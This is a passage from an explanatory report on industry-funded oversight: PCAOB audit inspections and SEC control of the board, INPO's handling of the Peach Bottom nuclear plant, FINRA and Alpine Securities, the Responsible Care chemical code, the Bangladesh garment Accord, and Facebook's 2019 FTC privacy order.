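Foreign companies that list their shares in the United States need auditors registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's at the time, refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Lamoreaux found no such gap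 before inspections began. Since all the companies faced American securities law, this is better evidence that inspection itself mattered, though countries that keep foreign inspectors out may still differ from the others in ways that changed over the same years.

Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found a less favourable result in *Auditing the Auditors*, which examined whether companies used the reports when choosing an auditor. Under the old system, audit firms with worse peer reviews tended to lose clients, but PCAOB reports had no comparable effect. The new inspectors were more independent, but their reports gave clients less information. Lennox and Pittman pointed out that peer reviewers had published an overall verdict and their criticisms of quality control, whereas the PCAOB gives no overall verdict and usually keeps such criticisms secret.

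PCAOB staff found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion on some significant point in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so neither figure describes audits in general, and the drop could mean that auditors did better work or that inspectors chose less risky audits.

On this evidence, inspections probably made audits better, especially by removing or frightening the weakest firms. The evidence that the PCAOB punished large firms effectively is much weaker. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counted 808 seriously defective audits by the American arms of the four largest firms in the PCAOB's first sixteen years of reports, and found that the PCAOB had fined those firms $6.5 million in total. An inspection finding does not prove misconduct, so most of those audits might never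 have justified a fine, but the firms' total fines were less than half the maximum fine for a single violation.

### Control through appointments and the budget

The SEC first remade the PCAOB in December 2017 by naming five new members at once. In June 2021, under a chairman appointed by President Biden, it dismissed the PCAOB's chairman, William Duhnke, and invited applications for all five seats. Because of the 2010 decision, it did not have to show cause. Two Republican commissioners objected that replacing the board with each new administration would defeat the purpose of staggered terms. Supporters of the change thought Duhnke's board had been too soft on auditors, and enforcement became tougher afterwards. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty until then. An appointing authority that can replace overseers at will can therefore make oversight stricter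 as well as weaker.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian advised that the provision did not qualify for the procedure that lets budget bills pass by a simple majority, and its supporters dropped it. In July the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins.

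The SEC then reshaped the PCAOB without new legislation. On 22 January 2026 it approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%. Atkins called the support fee a tax on public companies and said the SEC had a duty to keep it under control. Eight days later the SEC appointed a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY, and three other members (SEC (2026)). Their terms end in different years, as the Act requires, but the SEC filled four of the five seats at once.

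The new board has cut back some of the rules it inherited. In June it proposed dropping a requirement, adopted in 2024, for the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control systems (Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In September it adopted amendments to the same quality control standard after audit firms complained about the burden (Thomson Reuters (2026), in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). The PCAOB (2026) said the changes would lower costs without compromising its mission to protect investors. It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

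Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that Logothetis wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audit files and more on firms' quality control systems. The case for this is reasonable, since one weak system can spoil many audits. But the findings the public can see come from the file reviews, while the twelve-month rule keeps most criticism of quality control secret. Unless the PCAOB finds another way to report what it learns, the change could leave investors knowing less.

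The SEC may also take over some of the PCAOB's disciplinary work. In March 2026 it advertised for managers to run a new group that would investigate auditors, and the National Law Review suggested in response that the main responsibility for punishing auditors might be moving to the SEC. The PCAOB still does this work, and in November it reorganised its enforcement division into five units (Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The same month it adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, about an eighth below its 2025 level, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

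## Nuclear power and finance: regulators paid for by the industry they oversee

The accounting firms could stop the Public Oversight Board's inquiry because they controlled its money. Two other American overseers depend on money from the companies they inspect, and both have lasted much longer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates nuclear plants in private and has no legal power to close one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) can fine stockbroking firms and expel them from the business. Like the PCAOB, each oversees a whole industry, and their records show which kinds of oversight are possible with industry funding. This section compares them with a 1989 chemical industry code that had no inspectors and led to no expulsions.

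### How INPO evaluates a plant

American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses the same plants and can shut them down. According to INPO's account of itself in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, its member companies elect a board of senior executives every year. When INPO wrote the account, the board consisted of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member utilities. The board elects INPO's president, who reports to it, and the industry provides all the money. INPO therefore has almost no independence from the industry in who appoints its leaders, who can remove them and who funds it.

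INPO's evaluations are demanding. Its president, Zack Pate, described several of them in a letter of January 1988 about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), the president of the company that ran the plant, passed the letter on to the NRC. A team visits the plant with written objectives, such as that managers should monitor daily work. The evaluators watch the staff, take notes and write findings, each with a recommendation. INPO sends extracts to the utility's chief executive, who then attends an "exit meeting" where the team presents its results. INPO also gives the plant an overall rating, which Pate offered to discuss with the top executives in private. The best rating is 1, and in the 1980s the worst was 5. Plants with poor ratings received extra visits to check their progress.

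The rating also mattered to an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covered Peach Bottom on the condition that the plant's owner have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. The public does not see these reports, and INPO usually leaves out the plant's name when it passes on lessons to other plants. The argument for secrecy is that people admit mistakes more readily to a visiting engineer if their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. But secrecy also means that neighbours and investors cannot press a badly run plant to improve. Secrecy has sometimes failed once the government held a copy. For example, the NRC (2020) lists evaluations from 1982 and 1983 among its responses to a freedom of information request.

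### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran Peach Bottom, which had two working reactors. In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found that performance was declining and that supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. They returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant the lowest rating, 5. Pate told the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so he wrote again, and in April 1986 he went to Philadelphia to see the two top executives privately. That autumn the rating improved to 4.

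Nothing in Pate's chronology suggests that INPO knew by then how bad things were in the control room. In late 1986 the company had hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to managers about the operators' conduct, without result, and then went to the NRC. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency heard on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours.

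INPO kept pressing the owner after the shutdown, and in September 1987 it gave the plant a 5 again. At the exit meeting the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO its interviews with staff about the sleeping. INPO could not compel access, so Pate had to argue for it. He insisted that a safety organisation had an "inherent right to know", and the company eventually let one INPO manager read the interviews at headquarters. In them, staff described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

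On 11 January 1988 Pate bypassed the executives and wrote to a committee of the company's directors. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed head office, where no one appeared to have faced any consequences. He also asked the chief executive to send the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin forwarded it to the NRC on 29 January, saying that it raised no new substantive issues and that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

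The timing suggests the letter helped force him out. But the letter came more than nine months after the shutdown, when the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. The NRC's order had caused most of the financial damage. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost at about $250 million, mostly for replacement power and changes to the plant. That included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest the NRC had imposed. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that the agency also proposed fining 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in April 1989.

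INPO added a detailed case against senior management, which the fines on operators did not provide. Pate had warned the directors in August 1987 that the recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC without producing lasting change. The NRC's commissioners turned out to be sceptical too, and rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. Pate also thought the company was planning so many independent monitors that its own managers would feel less responsible, and that resentment of the General Electric engineers had probably made the operators' behaviour worse. He may have been right, but without those engineers the NRC might not have learned about the sleeping when it did.

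### How much INPO owes to the NRC

Joseph Rees concluded in a detailed 1994 study of INPO that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox recount in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that he also called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They note that INPO had other advantages. It dealt with few companies, and regulation limited the competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety had less to fear from a cheaper rival. But they suspect that the threat of enforceable penalties was what kept members from shirking. By their count, INPO had twice chosen to reveal its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown.

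Peach Bottom supports this view. More than two years of private warnings to executives who could have acted on them led to improvement plans and a reorganisation, but did not fix the problems in the control room. Still, nobody can cleanly separate INPO's effect from those of the NRC and the insurer, because all three worked on the same plants in the same years. INPO's Jeff Place, in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), gives the utilities' own staff most of the credit for four decades of improvement.

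### FINRA's basis in law

FINRA's link to the government is written into statute. *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc* (2024), a decision by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, traces the history of the industry's self-regulation to 1791, when New York securities traders agreed on fourteen rules for dealing with one another. After the crash of 1929, Congress created the SEC, then decided in 1938 that associations of brokers should do much of the regulating under the SEC's supervision. Since 1983, the law has required almost every securities firm to join one. FINRA, the only such association today, was formed in 2007, when an older brokers' association merged with the New York Stock Exchange's enforcement arm.

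FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation funded by its members' fees and fines, with no federal money. Members cannot easily withhold the money, because a brokerage that leaves FINRA generally has to leave the business. FINRA writes its own rules, but since 1975 rule changes have needed the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also add or delete rules itself.

FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), an article about that year's plans for a FINRA-style body for frontier AI. The article also reports a worry about "composition drift", in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and draw the board away from the public's priorities. The value of a public majority therefore depends on who fills the seats.

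FINRA's own examiners found in March 2023 that one firm was publishing inaccurate statistics on how well it carried out customers' orders, according to FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2026* (2026). The firm had corrected its software by April 2024, and it also had to write procedures for checking the figures, because it had none. FINRA can settle a case or take it to a hearing. In November 2026 a large brokerage agreed to a $4.2 million fine without admitting or denying the findings, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). FINRA found that the brokerage had approved more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking who the customers were. More than 50 customers had sent in a photograph of a landscape instead of identification. The brokerage also agreed to fix its controls and hire an independent consultant to review how it executed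 trades.

A firm that contests a case goes before a FINRA hearing panel and can then appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which may increase or reduce the penalty. The firm can next appeal to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, replaced a $100 annual account fee with one of $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that this and other charges were unreasonable and that Alpine had misused customers' property. It ordered the firm to pay restitution and stop the charges, and expelled it from FINRA. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold, and sued in federal court. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop and began a faster proceeding, which could have expelled the firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

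Alpine's main argument relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving government power to a private body without adequate government supervision. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Alpine was likely to succeed on one point, and that FINRA could not expel it until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary and did not limit FINRA's other powers. Judge Justin Walker would have gone further, writing that FINRA was probably "a private entity exercising significant executive authority", and that if so it "subverts the constitutional design", according to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA’s Constitutionality* (2024).

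The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. The same day, FINRA filed a rule change delaying such expulsions until the SEC could review them (Carlton Fields, *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial*). The case returned to the trial court, where Judge Beryl Howell dismissed it on 23 April 2026. She rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and held that the last, a demand for a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. Alpine's lawyer said the firm would appeal (Financial Planning, *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*). Separately, FINRA's appeals council upheld the expulsion in March 2025, pending review by the SEC, and Alpine filed its brief with the SEC that July (Alpine Securities, 2025).

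Howell held that FINRA is private, so none of its governors or staff are federal officers and the president has no constitutional power to supervise them. If her ruling survives, the argument used to strike down PCAOB members' protection from dismissal does not apply to FINRA's governors. The tradeoff is that FINRA has to accept SEC review before its most severe penalty takes effect.

### Is the SEC's supervision real?

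The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) argues that FINRA investigates, prosecutes and punishes people with almost no supervision while the cases are under way. The group, which campaigns against the power of federal agencies, cites the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose more than $70,000 in penalties on him and his firm. The SEC then took four years to decide his appeal, and a second round took another two. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best", because it relies on a record that FINRA's own process produced.

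Howell answered that the SEC can change any FINRA rule or decision. The SEC does sometimes overrule FINRA, as when it threw out $1.6 million in fines against Alpine's affiliate, Scottsdale Capital Advisors, and three of its officers. The defence lawyers called that result "extremely rare" in Law360's *SEC Rebukes FINRA On $1.6 Million Broker Fine*. Rare reversals could mean that the SEC defers too much or that FINRA usually gets its cases right. The complaint about delay is stronger, though the SEC was responsible for much of the delay in Black's case. An outside review of FINRA's enforcement in June 2026 recommended changes to make it more transparent, consistent and efficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup June 2026* (2026). The constitutional question is also still open. In October another broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's in-house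 fines (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

The chemical industry tried a gentler approach after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's directors described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the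 programme, partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

King and Lenox used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions, to follow 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant that emitted more than this got a worse score. They averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much the company's average improved from year to year.

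The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size and type. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began, and found that from 1990 the annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members.

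These figures do not prove that Responsible Care made its members worse. When King and Lenox compared companies before and after they joined or left, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. Few companies changed status, so this was a weak test. Members may also have reported their early emissions more fully, or had fewer easy cuts left to make. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, and the programme may have helped by drawing attention to companies outside it. But the study found no sign that membership made a company clean up faster, which was the programme's stated purpose.

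King and Lenox concluded that a code like this probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company is doing. The NRC played that role for INPO, and the SEC plays it for FINRA. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report had credited the study with helping to improve the programme.

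## Garment factories: the Bangladesh Accord's binding safety inspections

The Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed at least 1,138 people, most of them garment workers. Three weeks later, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract to have independent engineers inspect the brands' supplier factories. The first signatories were 40 brands, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. Unlike the chemical companies in Responsible Care, the Accord's brands accepted inspections they did not control and agreed that the unions could take them to arbitration if they broke their promises.

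### An inspector the brands paid but could not direct

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) set up a steering committee to run the Accord. The brands and the unions each chose up to three members, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee hired the chief safety inspector, set the inspector's pay and approved the budget. But it could not interfere with the inspector's work, including the timing of inspections and the publication of reports, unless there was "clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence". The inspector could not work for a brand, a union or a factory at the same time.

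Each brand paid in proportion to the volume of clothing it sourced from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The brands had committed more than $50 million over five years, according to the Accord's evidence in the Supreme Court of Bangladesh's *Writ Petition No. 8716 of 2017* (2018). Unlike the accounting firms that defied the Public Oversight Board, a brand that withheld its fee would have broken a contract with the unions. The inspector still depended to some extent on the brands, which filled nearly half the seats on the committee that reviewed the inspector's performance.

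Factory owners had a place on an advisory board but no seats on the Accord's steering committee. This kept them from overseeing the inspectors of their own factories, but it also gave them no vote on a programme that could put them out of business.

### How a factory lost its customers

The Accord's engineers inspected M. S. Dyeing, Printing & Finishing, a factory in Narayanganj, in January 2017. As at every factory, they checked for fire, electrical and structural hazards. The inspector then had two weeks to send a written report to the managers, the workers' representatives and the brands, and six weeks to publish it. The owner and the brands drew up a repair plan with deadlines and a way to pay for the work, and the chief inspector had to approve the plan.

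By 2017 the Accord had more than 100 engineers, who returned to each factory every three or four months. These visits mattered because owners' reports were unreliable. When engineers checked repairs that factories had reported as finished, they found about 23% of them missing or inadequate, according to the Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017).

A factory that fell too far behind first received a notice from the Accord, then a warning letter from the brands that bought from it. If it still did not cooperate, every signatory brand had to stop buying from it. M. S. Dyeing reached this stage on 24 July 2018, eighteen months after its inspection. The Bangladesh Accord's *M. S. Dyeing, Printing & Finishing Ltd* (2018) announced that the ban also covered two other factories with the same owner, Navy Fashion and Navy Hosiery, and would last at least 18 months. The owner could not move the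 work to a sister factory or replace one signatory's orders with another's.

If a building seemed about to collapse, engineers had to refer it to a government review panel rather than wait for repair deadlines. They had referred 39 by April 2017. The panel had four engineers: one from the Accord, one from a parallel programme run by American brands, and two from the government and a Bangladeshi university. It could overturn a recommendation to evacuate only if all four agreed, so the Accord's engineer could block a reversal. Brands had to require their suppliers to keep paying workers for up to six months while a factory was closed for repairs, and to let workers refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe.

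### Taking the brands to arbitration

The unions could also bring complaints against the brands under the contract. The steering committee had 21 days to decide a complaint. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the award.

IndustriALL and UNI brought two cases against global fashion brands, in July and October 2016. They alleged that the brands had not made suppliers repair their factories by the deadlines, and had not negotiated terms that let the suppliers afford the work (IndustriALL). The second allegation concerned one of the vaguest parts of the agreement, which required brands to make repairs "financially feasible" but let them choose how, for instance by paying higher prices, lending money or paying for the work directly. The Accord itself told the Bangladeshi court that brands only "sometimes" contributed to repairs,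 so factory owners bore much of the cost.

In September 2017 the three arbitrators ruled that they had jurisdiction and that the unions' claims could proceed. The Permanent Court of Arbitration administered the cases from The Hague, and its *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018) reports that both brands settled before the hearing planned for March 2018. In the second settlement, the brand agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a union fund for workers in supply chains (IndustriALL). The cases closed in July 2018, after the brands met all the terms. The Independent's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases closed* (2018) put the payments towards repairs at more than $2.3 million.

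The unions won monetary settlements from two large companies less than a year and a half after filing, without a regulator's help. However, the tribunal kept the brands' names secret, which spared them public embarrassment and probably meant the cases did less to deter other brands. Because both cases settled, the arbitrators never decided how much a brand must do or pay when a supplier misses its deadlines.

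### Repairs, delays and factories cut off

The Accord published its progress every quarter, and its successor reports in a similar form. In this table, the share of hazards fixed includes repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet checked.

| Date | Factories covered | Hazards found so far | Reported or confirmed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 1,660 | 95,293 | 50% |
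| April 2017 | 1,592 | 126,560 | 74% |
| June 2026 | 1,773 | 156,325 | 88% |

Engineers had confirmed about 64% of the repairs by April 2017 and 81% by June 2026. The 2026 figure, from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026), leaves out boilers. The number of hazards kept rising partly because engineers found more when they returned, including some that their hurried first inspections had missed.

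Most factories missed deadlines. The Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016) listed 1,182 factories as behind schedule in November 2015, and the number had risen to 1,360 by April 2017. The Accord counted a factory as late if it missed even one deadline, which meant that many late factories had made real progress. But only 61 factories had finished every repair from their first inspection. Structural faults, the kind that had brought down Rana Plaza, were the slowest to fix. By April 2017 factories had reported or completed 89% of the electrical repairs from first inspections and 72% of the fire repairs, but only 58% of the structural ones. A factory with a suspect building often had to commission an engineering study, which took about 45 days and then usually needed four to six rounds of review before repairs could begin.

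The Accord became more willing to cut off factories as the delays continued. Brands had stopped buying from seven suppliers by November 2015 and from 71 by April 2017. By about 2019 the Accord had barred 133 factories, according to Just Style. But it warned far more suppliers than it cut off, and by April 2017, 192 had improved enough for the Accord to withdraw or reduce the warning.

These figures are good evidence that the programme got repairs done, but they do not show how many deaths it prevented. In these figures, dust on electrical wiring counts the same as a building that might collapse. The rest of the industry was also under pressure to improve after Rana Plaza, so some repairs would have happened without the Accord.

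### The Alliance, run by the brands

American companies set up their own programme in 2013, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Like the Accord, it inspected factories and published results that could lead a supplier to lose customers. But the companies controlled it, and unions were not parties to it, so the unions had no contract to enforce against the companies.

The Alliance had completed about 90% of its factories' repair plans when it closed in 2018, according to The Financial Express' *Multinational renovation push after Rana plaza tragedy*. In November 2017 the Accord reported that 81% of the hazards found in first inspections had been repaired, including repairs that engineers had not yet checked (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*). These figures suggest that giving unions half the power did not make repairs faster, but they are weak evidence because the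 programmes measured progress differently and, in 2015, had 274 factories in common, which the Alliance inspected and the Accord then monitored. The programmes differed more clearly in what followed, as the Alliance's members wound it up and passed its factories to a Bangladeshi programme, while the Accord's brands and unions signed new agreements.

Each programme covered only factories that its members used. In March 2017, the two together covered 2,256 factories, which employed about 63% of the workers in Bangladesh's garment export industry, according to NYU Stern (2017).

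### Factory owners go to court

Owners who thought the Accord had treated them unfairly went to the Bangladeshi courts. Liberty Fashion Wears, which had employed about 5,000 people, lost its business in 2013 after consultants for the British retailer Tesco reported serious weaknesses in one of its buildings. Engineers from the factory owners' association called the building safe. The Accord relied on the consultants' report and declined to inspect. In 2015 another firm, appointed by the International Labour Organization, rated the factory green, its best category. After a court ordered the Accord to inspect, the Accord's engineers visited in March 2017, rated two buildings red and recommended evacuating them. The danger may well have been real, but this first inspection came almost four years after the factory had lost its customers.

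A second case threatened the whole programme. The Accord had cut off Smart Jeans, a manufacturer in Chattogram, whose chairman insisted he had carried out all the required safety measures (Mirdha, *HC questions legality of Accord's 3yr extension*). He sued, and in April 2018 the High Court barred the government from extending the Accord's stay in the country. The judges prolonged that order in May, days after the government had granted the Accord another six months (The Daily Star, *Accord's extension runs into trouble*). On 9 August they told the Accord's foundation to leave Bangladesh by 30 November (The Financial Express, *HC asks Stitching BD Accord to leave country by Nov 30*, 2018).

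The Accord could not easily resist a Bangladeshi court because its engineers worked in the country, but the court could not make foreign brands buy clothes there. Three weeks before the deadline, the Accord told its brands that if the order stood, they would have to stop buying from factories that were behind with repairs. The Financial Express reported that around 500 factories might lose business (*Around 500 RMG factories may lose business due to Accord's departure*).

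Each side could therefore do the other serious damage. In May 2019 the steering committee and the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association, the main owners' group, agreed to hand the inspections to a new body with owners on its board.

### The handover to the RMG Sustainability Council

The RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and inspections in June 2020. Brands, unions and factory owners have equal power on its board, so the unions' share fell from half to a third. The brands are still bound by their contract with the unions, but the council that now inspects the factories does not answer to the Accord.

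Three campaign groups examined the results in the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (2025). They have long supported the Accord and want unions to have at least half the votes, but much of their evidence comes from the council's own records. These show that the council cut off 24 factories in 2021, 17 in 2022, 12 in 2023 and five in the first ten months of 2024. The number may have fallen because most of the worst factories had already closed or improved, or because the council had made its rules more lenient. A factory facing its final warning could get extra time for showing "willingness", or for having fixed 90% of the hazards found in its first inspection, even if the remaining 10% included a missing fire alarm.

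The campaigners have stronger evidence from customs records, which show that most barred factories kept exporting. Under the 2019 deal, cutting off one factory no longer automatically barred its sister factories. In exchange, the owners' associations promised to withdraw a barred factory's export paperwork within four weeks. If they missed that deadline, the sister factories would lose their Accord orders. The campaigners compared the date of each ban with later shipments, allowing 60 days for goods already on the way. Of the 57 factories barred under the council up to October 2024, at least 44 were still exporting after the 60 days, and at least 13 were supplying brands that had signed the Accord. Where the campaigners had full data, the associations took more than 13 months on average to withdraw the paperwork. The council never punished a sister factory for the delay.

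The 2013 agreement did not cover boilers, and the owners' association resisted when the Accord tried to add them in 2019. The association's president at the time said that "self-monitoring must begin". By December 2024, four years after the council launched its boiler programme, it had not completed inspections at 1,211 of 1,476 factories. The council had reported no inspection of the boiler that exploded a month later at HDF Apparels, a factory in the programme, injuring at least 30 workers.

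The council has since hired more engineers and caught up on inspections. By June 2026 it had inspected boilers at 1,302 of the 1,387 factories that had them and found critical faults in 641 boilers. Nearly half of those were out of use, permanently or until repairs were complete. But engineers had confirmed only 13% of the repairs across all the boiler hazards the council had found. The campaigners blame such delays on the council's board, not its senior staff, who they think have worked competently within the limits set for them.

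### The International Accord in 2025 and 2026

The brands and unions replaced the original contract with a wider one, the International Accord, which also covers Pakistan. They renewed it in 2023 for three years, with an automatic extension for three more (International Accord (2023)). By September 2026 it had 300 signatory brands, more than any earlier version, and they bought from over 2,000 factories in the two countries (International Accord (2026)). Joining is still voluntary, and when the agreement for Pakistan came up for renewal at the start of 2026, four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not sign (IndustriALL).

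In Bangladesh the Accord also planned to let workers complain about wages, overtime and other matters beyond safety. The change was due to begin in November 2025, but by February 2026 it was on hold and the council's board had approved a slower introduction, according to an update accompanying the International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026). In April 2026 the Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories still had not fixed all their hazards. The brands and unions were then still preparing to negotiate the renewal of the agreement that covers Bangladesh, which expires on 31 December 2026.

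## Facebook's 2019 privacy order: oversight imposed by a regulator

Facebook accepted oversight in 2019 to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had accused it of breaking an earlier privacy order. The brands in the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, volunteered for outside inspection. Facebook, now called Meta, had to create a privacy committee of its directors, stop its chief executive from dismissing certain compliance staff on his own, and let an outside assessor examine its privacy programme for twenty years.

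The arrangement falls short of a standards board. The committee is part of the company's board of directors, and its power comes from the FTC's order, which the government can enforce with fines. It is separate from Meta's Oversight Board, which the company set up voluntarily to rule on individual posts.

### The first order and Cambridge Analytica

In 2011 the FTC charged Facebook with deceiving users about who could see their data. Facebook settled, and a 2012 order required it to describe its privacy practices truthfully, run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers did the assessments.

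Journalists reported in March 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used a personality quiz to collect data on millions of Facebook users. The FTC investigated and alleged that Facebook had let outside developers collect data about users' friends, despite privacy settings that appeared to prevent it. It also alleged that Facebook had enforced its rules less strictly against developers that brought in more money. Chopra (2019), one of the FTC's five commissioners, pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that these failures took place while PricewaterhouseCoopers was evaluating the company. He added that monitors often lack independence from the firms that pay them.

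The FTC approved a new settlement with Facebook in July 2019 by three votes to two. Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the FTC, federal judge Timothy Kelly entered the court's part of the settlement on 23 April 2020. The FTC then put the new privacy order into force.

### What the order required

The *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2019) contains the full terms, which divide control over the main posts as follows.

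| Post | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy committee member | The board, but only on the recommendation of a nominating committee of independent directors | The board, on the same condition; special rules apply to removal as a director |
| Compliance officer | The company, with the privacy committee's approval | The company, if a majority of the privacy committee agrees |
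| Assessor | The company, with the approval of the privacy committee and the FTC | The company, if a majority of the privacy committee agrees |

The privacy committee must meet at least four times a year. Managers brief it every quarter, and it also meets the assessor without them. But the order gives it no power to stop a product or rewrite the privacy programme, and leaves directors' legal duties unchanged. Chopra noted that those duties are to shareholders, not users. He called the committee "largely powerless" and wrote that its only clear power was to check that the company had assembled the required paperwork. That slightly understates its role, because it can also block the dismissal of the compliance officers and the assessor.

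Facebook had to amend its corporate charter to protect committee members. Removing one from the board of directors for good-faith committee work now takes two-thirds of shareholders' votes, even if another reason is given as a pretext. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled nearly 60% of the votes in 2019, so he would have needed other shareholders' support. But the protection does not cover re-election, and Zuckerberg's votes alone can decide who wins a seat. The board could also take a member off the committee without a shareholder vote if the nominating committee recommended it, and the nominating committee's members are also directors who depend on Zuckerberg's votes.

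The FTC (2019) announced that only the privacy committee, not the chief executive, could remove the compliance officers. The order's wording is a little weaker, since it lets the company remove them if the committee agrees. Still, Zuckerberg cannot remove a compliance officer from the post on his own, so the officers have better protection than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had in 2024.

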